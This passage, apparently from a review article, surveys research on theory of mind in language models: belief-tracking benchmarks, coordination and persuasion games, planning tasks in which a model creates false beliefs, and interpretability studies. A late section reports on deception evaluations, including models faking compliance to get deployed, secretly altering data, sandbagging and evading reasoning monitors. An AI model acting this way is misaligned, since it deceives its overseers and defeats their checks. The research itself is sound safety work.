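The reminder is the most informative of these because it only repeats the awareness question and whatever answer the model gave. It still raised GPT-4o's behaviour score by 33 points. So GPT-4o could predict what an unaware person would do, but without the reminder it often didn't take the person's awareness into account.

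Judgement is harder. With the same reminder, GPT-4o and Llama still scored below 50 per cent, although the relevant belief was in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar trouble with a story in which William has an infected spider bite on his stomach and a coworker invites him to play beach volleyball. When told to think about awareness, it wrote that the coworker might not know about the bite, but still answered that expecting William to accept was unreasonable. It answered correctly only when it also had the reminder.

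Reasoning models do some of this thinking without a special prompt, but not reliably. o1-preview scored best on behaviour, using an average of 536 tokens (words or pieces of words) to answer a question about a two-sentence story. Its successor, o1, did much worse, and turning up the reasoning effort raised its scores by less than two points. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, got the same behaviour score as Claude 3 Opus, an older model that answers without reasoning first.

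### A tailor and a surgeon pick a word

In SimpleToM, the model observes a situation without taking part in it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google, 2026) makes the model a participant in a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). Two copies of the same model see the same four words and, without communicating, must choose the same one to win. The name refers to a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on in such situations because it stands out to everyone.

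Each copy plays someone with a profession. The facts that matter are the two professions, and a player might not know the other's. The instructions always state who knows what, and both players know this. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

Suppose each player knows the other's profession. The tailor could choose *fabric* and the surgeon could choose *scalpel*, but neither has reason to expect the other to choose the same word. *Stitches* is the only word that belongs to both trades, so both should choose it.

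Now suppose that the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the partner. The surgeon's profession is the only one both players know, so the surgeon should choose the most typically surgical word, *scalpel*, and rely on the partner to do the same. The tailor can see that *stitches* suits both of them, but must realise that the surgeon can't see this, and so should also choose *scalpel*.

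If neither player knows the other's profession, and both know this, their own professions don't help them choose. Rocca and colleagues take the right answer to be *bicycle*, a common word unconnected to either trade. Both players can see that it is the odd one out without knowing anything about each other. This answer is less compelling than the other two, because a player might instead choose *stitches* because it links *fabric* and *scalpel*.

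| Who knows the other's profession? | Right word | Likely choice of a tailor who treats private knowledge as shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | stitches |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | stitches or fabric |
| Neither | bicycle | fabric |

The top row shows that when both players know everything, a model can win without separating its own knowledge from its partner's. It can look for the word that fits both professions.

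### One strong player and thirteen others

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games per model, one for each combination of ten word sets, three conditions and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 across 14 models. One prompt asks only for a word, another tells the model to think step by step, and the third tells it to think about what the other player will do, given what each knows about the other.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right word in nearly every game when one or both players knew, whatever the prompt. When neither knew, it did poorly unless the prompt drew attention to the other player.

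Most of the other models failed more than half of the games even when both players knew, either by choosing different words or by agreeing on the wrong one. When only one player knew, they typically agreed on the right word in 20 to 30 per cent of games. Two players choosing at random, each with one chance in four of being right, would do so about 6 per cent of the time, so the models weren't simply guessing. When neither knew, most models agreed in 10 to 30 per cent of games with the prompt about the other player, and almost never with the other two prompts.

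The most common error in the two harder conditions was to treat private knowledge as shared. When only the tailor knew, most failures occurred because the tailor chose *fabric* or *stitches* without allowing for the surgeon's ignorance. One model reasoned that "the surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although its instructions stated the opposite. When neither knew, models mostly chose the word for their own profession, as if anyone would think of it. When both players knew, the errors were different. One tailor rejected the surgical words as too obvious and chose *fabric*, reasoning that surgeons work with tissues, which are a kind of fabric.

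EAST is a small pilot study. Each score for one model in one condition with one prompt is based on ten games, and two of the ten word sets pair a tailor with a surgeon. No people have played it for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on word sets it had written, so the right answers reflect its own word associations, such as which word best suits a surgeon, and this may inflate its score. The other models tested were Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and twelve open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest is little evidence about other leading models.

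### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Such results support the argument in *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour or what lies behind it. A system that acts needs *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt its own behaviour to other people's. When we test people, we assume that someone who can make a prediction will also use it. Riemer and colleagues think we can't assume this about language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a "knowing-doing gap".

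Their simplest example is Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who plays the same move 100 times in a row. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's move. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is the reward a player misses by not playing the best response. If the best possible player would earn *r\**ₜ in round *t* and the model earns *r*ₜ, then

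regret over *T* rounds = Σ (*r\**ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, the best response is Paper, which earns 1 every round. A player who picks all three moves equally often earns 0 on average and so has a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
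|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

LLaMA-2 almost always predicted the partner's move but played hardly better than at random. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability is sound against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it misses easy wins against someone who only plays Rock. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, predicted poorly but played very well. It was less successful against a partner whose moves depended on its own, and its regret rose to 0.91.

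Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when people only want a prediction and will make the decision themselves. Their argument is about systems we allow to act, and it is convincing for those. But they probably overestimate people. Gu and colleagues cite work by Ian Apperly on a laboratory task in which adults often make mistakes when they have to allow for what another person can't see. Functional theory of mind also still concerns what a system does, so it doesn't settle Hu, Sosa and Ullman's question of whether models work things out as people do.

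### Noticing that a belief matters

A model may also fail before it has any belief to use. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether anyone's beliefs matter, and how many layers of belief to consider, and then works out what those beliefs are. Someone who misjudges the depth may miss a partner's bad intentions by thinking too little about the partner's mind, or imagine them by thinking too much. Wagner and colleagues argue that most tests remove the first step and leave mainly a logic problem, because a question such as "What does John think?" already indicates that a belief matters.

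They tested this with 100 questions from FANToM and 100 from HiToM, a set of Sally-Anne-like stories with up to four layers of belief. The models had to state how many layers each question involved, but not answer it. "What day is it today?" involves none, and "What day does John think it is today?" involves one. GPT-4o was right 92 per cent of the time on HiToM and 86 per cent on FANToM, and did better still when it reasoned first. When asked to answer HiToM's questions, GPT-4 had got only 59 per cent right. The models' scores were the same whether or not they saw the story, so the wording of the question was enough. This supports the complaint about the tests, but it doesn't show that models are good at the first step, because counting the layers in a question that spells them out is much easier than thinking of a belief that nobody has mentioned.

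SimpleToM's behaviour question comes closer to testing that, since neither the story nor the question refers to what Mary knows. GPT-4o got the snake question wrong because its reasoning left out what the neighbour knew. EAST's instructions, by contrast, state who knows what, and one of its prompts tells the model to think about it. Weaker models often reasoned about the other player's knowledge but got it wrong. In many other failed games, Rocca and colleagues found that the model had tracked both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly. The same wrong answer can therefore come from failing to consider a belief, misjudging it or failing to act on it.

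### Demands that are not about minds

Bloom and German argued that a child may understand belief and still fail the false-belief task, because the task requires more than that understanding. The same argument applies to models on these tests. To judge whether an action was reasonable, a model needs a standard of reasonableness. To win at EAST, it needs to know which words people associate with which jobs and which of several defensible words to choose. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, it has to follow a long record of earlier rounds and work out which move is best.

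Riemer and colleagues' own experiments provide the best evidence for this reply. They told another model, Llama 3 70B, what the partner's next move would be, so it had nothing left to infer about the partner. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple learning program, which had to discover the partner's habits and the rewards for itself. Regret fell to 0.15 when they also told the model to maximise its reward, and to 0.10 when they then removed the table of payoffs from the prompt. They attribute the difficulty to reasoning over long contexts, which has no special connection with minds.

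The learning program keeps a record of which moves have paid off and has no concept of a partner who believes anything, yet it beat nearly every language model on the functional measure. Riemer and colleagues say they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour and don't require a system to have an explicit model of a mind. Either high or low regret in such a simple game is therefore weak evidence about whether a system understands what others believe.

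The same doubt applies to much of the failure on EAST. When both players know everything, the game has the same wording and goal but hardly requires a model to think about knowledge, yet most models still failed more than half of those games. Only the further drop in the other two conditions suggests trouble tracking who knows what. The models' written reasoning helps support that interpretation, since some plainly misstated what their partner knew.

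The reply is much weaker against SimpleToM's behaviour question. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent without changing what else the question requires. The model could correctly state, when asked, that the person was unaware, but it had failed to use this without the reminder. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read about a banned hormone in the burgers at a restaurant where its user, a professional athlete, often eats. If it assumes he also knows, it won't think to warn him. Warning him would mean changing what he believes, which neither SimpleToM nor EAST requires a model to do.

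## NCP-ExploreToM: acting so that someone comes to believe something

An assistant can change what someone believes without arguing with them. If its user's friend has a delayed flight, it can put the latest flight data where the user will notice it. An agent that has done something wrong could also leave evidence against another agent where people will find it. Both examples come from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts a question-answering test called ExploreToM into NCP-ExploreToM, where NCP stands for "non-conversational planning". The model is told what a character should come to believe, then moves people and objects around until the character believes it.

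### A story generator with two records

*Explore Theory-of-Mind*, by Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), describes a program that builds stories from permitted actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something. The program keeps one record of the world and another of what each character believes, and updates them after each action. Suppose Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, so both know the apple is salted. Beth then leaves and texts Charles about the salt. The apple hasn't changed, but Charles now knows about the salt, and Anne doesn't know that he knows. The program can also let someone watch in secret or miss an event while looking at a phone. It takes the answers to its questions from the two records, and a person who checked 100 answers agreed with 99.

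ToMi's stories come out of a similar program, but ExploreToM also searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. For each partial story *s*, it calculates

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

and extends the stories with the lowest totals. Here *g*(*s*) is the share of questions about *s* that the model answers correctly. The second term, *h*(*s*), is a smaller penalty for stories that seem unlikely to meet the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. The program estimates it by trying out random continuations.

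On the worst of 18 sets of actions, GPT-4o got 9 per cent of the questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. The search had picked each model's stories because they were hard for that model, so these figures are easy to misread. On other sets, GPT-4o scored as high as 77 per cent.

The models often got plain facts wrong. GPT-4o was right 58 per cent of the time on questions that different characters would have answered differently, but only 37 per cent on questions that everyone would have answered the same way, where keeping track of events was enough. GPT-3 had shown the opposite pattern on ToMi, with nearly perfect FACT scores and poor MIND scores. A model that has lost track of the apple can't work out who is wrong about it, so some of the failures on ExploreToM are weak evidence about theory of mind.

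### Giving Olivia a false belief

Slater and colleagues kept the two records but dropped the search for hard stories. The model gets a list of things that must be true at the end, and it decides where the characters go. The characters believe only what they have observed, and they observe everything that happens in the room they are in.

One of the paper's examples has three requirements: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in the reception. Everyone and everything starts in the same room. This plan works:

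| Step | Laptop (FACT) | Olivia (FACT) | Where Olivia believes the laptop is (MIND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| 2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria | break room | cafeteria | break room |
| 3. Move the laptop to the reception | reception | cafeteria | break room |

The planner needs both records at every step. At step 1, Olivia has to be in the break room with the laptop, or she won't form the belief. At step 2, the planner must record that she keeps the belief when she leaves and that the laptop stays behind. At step 3, it must track where she is, because carrying the laptop through the cafeteria would correct her belief.

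If steps 2 and 3 were reversed, Olivia would watch the laptop leave the break room and then go to the cafeteria. She and the laptop would end up in the same places as in the original order, but she would no longer believe that the laptop was in the break room. Without the MIND record, a planner would track only facts and could not tell the good plan from the bad one. If it tracked only Olivia's beliefs, it could not check after step 2 whether her belief was still true and the laptop still had to be moved.

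Slater and colleagues made 24 basic goals of this kind, some of which concern what one character believes about another's belief. They combined up to three basic goals at a time to get 120 goals, and set each one in five different places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks. Six models attempted every task. Forty people did fifteen tasks each, so there is one human attempt per task.

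### GPT-5 and the people

For each of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the researchers also wrote a question version. A program generated a story that reached the same goal, and the model had to answer a question about each part of it. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly.

| | Action, true-belief goals | Action, false-belief goals | Questions, false-belief goals |
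|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group, and its whole advantage came from the false-belief goals. The comparison is not exact, because people dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. The researchers gave people pictures because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with a text version. They also screened out anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks, which should have raised the human score.

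The two Haiku models, the oldest in the test, did about as well as people on true-belief goals but failed practically every false-belief goal. Slater and colleagues argue that even a true-belief goal requires theory of mind, since the character has to be present to see the relevant event. But everyone starts in the same room, so a model can probably meet many of these goals by arranging the objects as instructed, without tracking who is watching. That would be a new form of the reality default, and it would explain both scores.

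The researchers' regression puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success (successes divided by failures) on a false-belief goal at about a sixth of its odds on a true-belief goal. This exaggerates the gap in the tasks Claude actually did. It passed 64 per cent of the true-belief tasks and 48 per cent of the false-belief tasks, so its odds fell by about half, from 1.8 to 0.9. The regression estimates part of the effect jointly for all six models, including the two Haikus, and its figure strictly applies to a goal with no parts.

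Slater and colleagues call it a positive signal for alignment that models succeed less often at creating false beliefs than true ones, because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. I'm not sure this is very reassuring. Creating a false belief is harder for anyone, since it requires hiding something, and people's success rate fell by 35 points, while GPT-5's fell by only 8. The researchers also note that the gap was much smaller for the most capable model.

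They also describe GPT-5 as less robust than people because its pass rate varied more across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with about one for people. This is weak evidence, because with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of three or four points.

### Passing the task and failing the questions

People who design tests for AI agents usually assume that answering questions about a situation is easier than acting in it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this was plainly true. It passed the question version of 370 false-belief tasks, but could carry out only 132 of those 370. GPT-5's results look quite different:

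| GPT-5, false-belief tasks | Passed the action | Failed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the questions | 276 | 62 |
| Failed the questions | 74 | 28 |

In 74 tasks, GPT-5 gave a character a false belief but failed the questions about a story in which the same thing happened. If its results on the two versions were unrelated, we would expect about 81 such cases, so its answers to the questions barely predicted which tasks it could carry out. It succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had passed and 73 per cent of those whose questions it had failed.

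The ranking of the four newer models also reverses between the questions and the actions, though Sonnet and Opus differ by only one task on the questions. Someone choosing among the four by their answers would have picked Gemini, which was the worst at acting.

A defender of question-answering tests can attribute Gemini's failures to planning, since a model may understand what Olivia believes and still fail to plan the right moves between rooms. That argument doesn't work for GPT-5's 74 tasks, because there the model failed the question-answering version, which was supposed to be less demanding. Luck is not a good explanation for its success at acting either, because the Haiku models' scores show how seldom a model brings about a false belief by accident.

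Slater and colleagues suggest that the action version may suit GPT-5 better because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. A simpler possibility is that the action version is easier, because the model can choose a short plan that is easy to track instead of following a sequence of events made up by a program. GPT-5 also got only one attempt at each version, so in some of the 74 cases it may have slipped on one question out of several.

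If any of these explanations is right, a wrong answer about a story is poor evidence that a model couldn't influence what someone believes in practice. Earlier researchers studying functional theory of mind mostly warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model will use what it can correctly state.

### Finding out what the other person knows

NCP-ExploreToM is unrealistically easy in one respect, because the model can deduce what Olivia believes from its own moves and the rules. With real people, someone who wants to change a belief usually has to find out what it is first. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a persuasion game called MindGames.

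The persuader wants a partner to choose proposal A over B and C. In one game about AI policy, the partner dislikes fast development, likes public trust and starts out preferring C. The persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. But if the persuader also reveals that B would both slow development and increase public trust, the partner will choose B. The rules forbid lying, so the persuader has to choose which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

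The partner is a simple program that always chooses the best proposal given the information it has. It answers questions about its information and preferences but discloses nothing unless asked. The persuader can see both from the start in the REVEALED condition but has to ask about them in the HIDDEN condition. Moore and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, o3, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

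| Persuader | REVEALED | HIDDEN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

A persuader who reveals six facts at random wins about 7.5 per cent of the time, so o3 did no better than chance in the HIDDEN condition. People weren't good at the game, but they did at least as well when they had to ask as when they didn't.

The models mostly failed because they didn't ask what their partner knew and wanted. In the 2025 experiment, people asked about all of this in about 40 per cent of games, and no model did so in more than 23 per cent. In the later experiment, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per HIDDEN game, when two well-chosen ones would have been enough. People revealed 2.5 and asked more questions.

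Moore and colleagues changed the format so that o1-preview had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn. It then won 80 per cent of its HIDDEN games, though they ran only twenty. It could evidently use the answers once it had them. The reminder in SimpleToM had a similar effect.

GPT-5's success at moving Olivia around is therefore more comparable to o1-preview's 78 per cent than to its 18 per cent. Nobody has reported how GPT-5 does when the characters' beliefs are hidden. It may well be better at asking than o3 was, but the result with Olivia doesn't show that.

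Models can be good at changing people's minds even if they never ask what those people think. When Moore and colleagues had people play the partner's role instead of a program, o3 won 51 per cent of the HIDDEN games and human persuaders won 34 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant, but o3's lead in the REVEALED games was. o3 also did better than human persuaders in a third experiment, in which the partners acted on their own values. People may volunteer what they know without being asked, and rhetoric works on them, so a system can persuade them well while keeping a poor record of what they believe.

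The researchers conclude that o3 relies on learned associations, while people have a causal model of how beliefs lead to choices. They also acknowledge that o3's failures against the program could come from poor multi-step planning or from how little its partner reveals. The o1-preview result with the explicit choice fits the planning explanation fairly well.

### From an informal test to system cards

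AI safety researchers took an early interest in this ability because a system must predict what its supervisors will conclude in order to deceive them. In one informal test, a researcher asked GPT-3 how a supervised AI could achieve its own goals. Its answer was that the AI could hack the monitoring or convince its supervisors that its goals matched theirs. The researcher found this only a little interesting, since the model may have been imitating text about deception, and describing manipulation doesn't show that it was trying to deceive anyone.

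Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI published the model's system card, its report on safety tests. Apollo found that GPT-4o was good at answering questions about others' beliefs but weak at using such reasoning when acting as an agent. Apollo's summary in *Scheming research* gives this weakness as a reason GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

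The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini, separates the two abilities in a table. "Explicit" theory of mind means answering questions about simple stories, and all three models tested, including GPT-4o, got the top rating. "Applied" theory of mind is tested with four tasks in which an agent has to exploit, maintain or create a false belief in someone else. o1-preview was rated moderate on these tasks, and the other two models were rated weak. In other scenarios, where the model discovered that its developers' goals conflicted with its own, o1-preview sometimes went along with the developers during testing, reasoning that this would get it deployed and free to pursue its own goal.

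When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, Apollo Research's part of the *o1 system card* (2024) no longer had theory-of-mind ratings. It reports how often the model took certain actions in staged conflicts with its developers or users, such as secretly altering data in 19 per cent of runs of one task. Apollo's summaries of its tests for each later system card, up to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, mention strategic deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, but none lists theory of mind as a separate test.

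This change is reasonable if the aim is to find out what models do, but it makes it harder to tell why a model never deceives anyone in a test. The model may be unable or disinclined to, and a separate test of the ability helps to tell which. Apollo's argument about GPT-4o depended on the model's inability. GPT-5's results with false-belief goals suggest that this argument is much weaker for newer models, although moving laptops around is far simpler than deceiving a developer.

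### Being able to and being inclined to

Slater and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 is inclined to deceive. They gave it the goal of making someone believe something false but no reason to want it, so their results provide no evidence about when a model would choose to mislead someone.

The 19 per cent figure for o1 comes from runs in which Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal strongly. When the researchers gave it the goal without that instruction, it still altered the data in 6 per cent of runs. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the drop reflects a change in its inclination.

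OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar split. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. Yet OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also measured "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. Here the observer is the evaluator, and nobody has asked the model to think about them, so this comes closer to measuring inclination than a task with a set goal does. But OpenAI can count only the metagaming that Astra writes down, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

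## How language models keep belief and reality apart internally

The reasoning a model writes down may leave out much of how it reached its answer, but researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while producing that answer. These are more direct evidence of whether models work out beliefs as people do, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguished from giving the same answers. Most of these experiments use short passages that state the facts, as ToMi's stories did. A passage might tell the model what colour a cup is, for example, and the model has to keep that separate from what a character believes.

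### Reading a colour and replacing it

A language model splits its input into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next word from the activations of the last token.

A researcher can give a language model the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" or "Anna believes the cup is red", followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" for it to complete. To find where the model stores the colour, the researcher can record its activations on many such sentences and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the blue sentences from the red ones. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the colour, but the model might not use that information when it answers.

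Activation patching tests whether the model uses them. The researcher runs the model on the red sentence, copies some of its activations into the same place in a run on the blue sentence, and leaves everything else alone. If the model now answers "red", the copied activations carried the colour. A related method, steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, such as the average difference between the activations for two kinds of sentence.

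### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on the activations of every attention head in Mistral-7B, a small open model. The inputs were BigToM stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk, and the statement is about the milk. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true.

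| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Is it true? | Would Noor think it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | It contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | It contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | It contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | It contains oat milk | no | yes |

Probes could read what was true from many attention heads. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

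The table shows that probing for Noor's belief is a more demanding test than probing for the truth. The statement about almond milk is true whether or not Noor sees the swap, so a probe for the truth can work without any information about her. A probe for her belief works only if the activations combine the statement with what she saw.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found the same contrast in twelve models of different sizes. Their probes could read the truth from the first layers, with 95 per cent accuracy even in a model with only 70 million parameters, which suggests that reading the truth takes little understanding of the story. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy on beliefs was about 80 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and about 60 per cent for a Pythia model of similar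 size, and generally improved with size and further training. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes attention heads of this kind in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes video.

A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers might find a pattern even in random labels, so Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels. Accuracy fell to chance, which means the probes weren't simply fitting noise. But adding ten random tokens before the statement, or a second statement from an unrelated story, made the representation of the character's belief harder to read, while the truth remained easy to read.

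Both groups then used steering to change the models' answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in the direction their probes associated with a statement that is false but that Noor would believe. The table shows the effect on Mistral and on a DeepSeek model of similar size.

| | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
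| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Mistral got better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but it got hardly any more pairs right, so the steering seems mostly to have made it more likely to answer that people are mistaken. Bortoletto and colleagues got better results by calculating the direction differently. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 went from 47 to 91 per cent of pairs correct, with gains on both true and false beliefs. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks the relevant information about the character. The reminders in SimpleToM led to the same conclusion.

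### First drink, second drink

Probes can locate a belief without showing how the model gets from the story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque. If the story doesn't say that Carla can see what Bob is doing, the right answer to "What does Carla believe the jar contains?" is "unknown".

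Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it keeps three of these marks together: first character, first container and first drink. A question about what Bob believes is in the jar puts the marks for Bob ("first character") and the jar ("first container") at the end of the prompt. Attention heads match these with the marks at "beer" and retrieve "first drink". The model then looks back again to retrieve the word that "first drink" stands for. The researchers call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

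The researchers have striking evidence that the model works out "first drink" before it fetches the word itself. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee. The question is about Carla's cup, which holds the coffee. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is tea. The researchers copied the activations of the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have represented something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

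Some stories also contain sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model forms a mark for this relation while processing the sentence, then uses the mark to look up what Bob could have learned when it processes the question. To test this, the researchers took a story in which the character couldn't see and patched in activations from one in which he could. Up to layer 23, patching the visibility sentence alone changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. After layer 31, patching the question alone was enough. Between those layers they had to patch both, as expected if the model was matching a mark in the question to one in the sentence.

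This is the most detailed account of how a model can use what a character saw, but the task is simple because the text states outright who can see whom. A character who misses something doesn't know about it, rather than having a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in BigToM's stories, which do include false beliefs. The experiments used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes better than its failures.

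### Anna's belief about a red cup

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) put a belief and a conflicting fact into the same passage: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences. The right answer is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is". The third sentence, "The cup is", doesn't specify whether to give Anna's belief or the fact.

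To test whether the model stores a believed colour differently from a real one, the researchers used a search method to find a small part of the activations at the colour word that would change the answer about Anna when replaced with the same part from another passage. If the other passage had green, the model would now answer that Anna thinks the cup is green. They then replaced the same part of the activations at the word for the real colour and asked about reality. In Qwen2.5-14B, this was 95 per cent as effective at changing the answer as it had been for the belief, even though the search had used only questions about beliefs.

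Steele and colleagues call this part a value slot. The passage contains both colours at once, each at its own word, so the slot is not a single place. The two colours share a format, and the part that determines the colour doesn't indicate whether it is Anna's belief or the truth.

The model selects between the believed colour and the real one at the end of the question. To show this, the researchers took activations from a question about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, such as Ben's belief that a hat is green. They copied a small part of these activations into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The answer would become "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or "blue" if it carried an instruction to use the believed colour. It became "blue" every time. Activations from a question about reality had the opposite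 effect, changing the answer about Anna's belief from "blue" to "red" every time.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the slot on the other kind of question, relative to its own kind | 95% | 89% | 87% |
| Answers that switch between belief and reality when the researchers copy in the selecting part | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that take the colour of the other object | 0% | 0% | 0% |
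| Largest effect of the belief selector on reality questions, or the reverse | 16% | 0% | 1% |

The last row shows that the model has one selecting part for belief and another for reality, with little crossover between their functions. In the other Qwen models, this crossover was at most 28 per cent, just under the 30 per cent limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2.

Copying something into a model can change its answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the selectors from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, removing the belief selector reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality selector reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B started lower, at 60 and 77 per cent, and fell to similar levels. Removing a random part of the same size made little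 difference. The models therefore depend on these selectors even when nothing is copied in.

These experiments also illustrate a weakness of probes. At the colour word, the part that controls the colour works the same way for belief and reality, and the model selects between them later. Yet a probe at that word could distinguish the belief's colour from the real one with perfect accuracy, so someone who had used only probes might conclude that the model separates belief from reality there.

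### Falling back on reality

After the researchers removed the belief selector, the models' answers about Anna moved towards the real colour, even though the models still had the believed colour stored at an earlier word. A model could therefore make the error of defaulting to reality after correctly working out the belief.

The models also completed the unspecific sentence "The cup is" with the cup's real colour 75 to 100 per cent of the time. Steele and colleagues take this as a sign that the models start from reality. Most people would complete the sentence the same way, so the answer isn't a mistake.

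Language models can make mistakes about nested beliefs. In one passage, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, answered correctly only 9 per cent of the time because it kept naming the real colour. The instruction-trained version scored 94 per cent. A prompt that led the base version through the two steps raised its score to almost 100 per cent, so it could evidently combine the beliefs when the prompt cued it to.

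### Stated beliefs and inferred ones

The passage about the red cup states Anna's belief, so answering correctly requires little theory of mind. Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model has to infer. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers changed whom Carol saw, the answer about her belief changed in about 99 per cent of cases. The slot found with stated beliefs also worked for inferred ones, and the slot found with inferred beliefs worked for stated ones. In models without instruction training, these slots kept 74 to 97 per cent of their usual effect. In one instruction-trained Qwen model, the effect of the stated-belief slot on inferred beliefs fell to 47 per cent.

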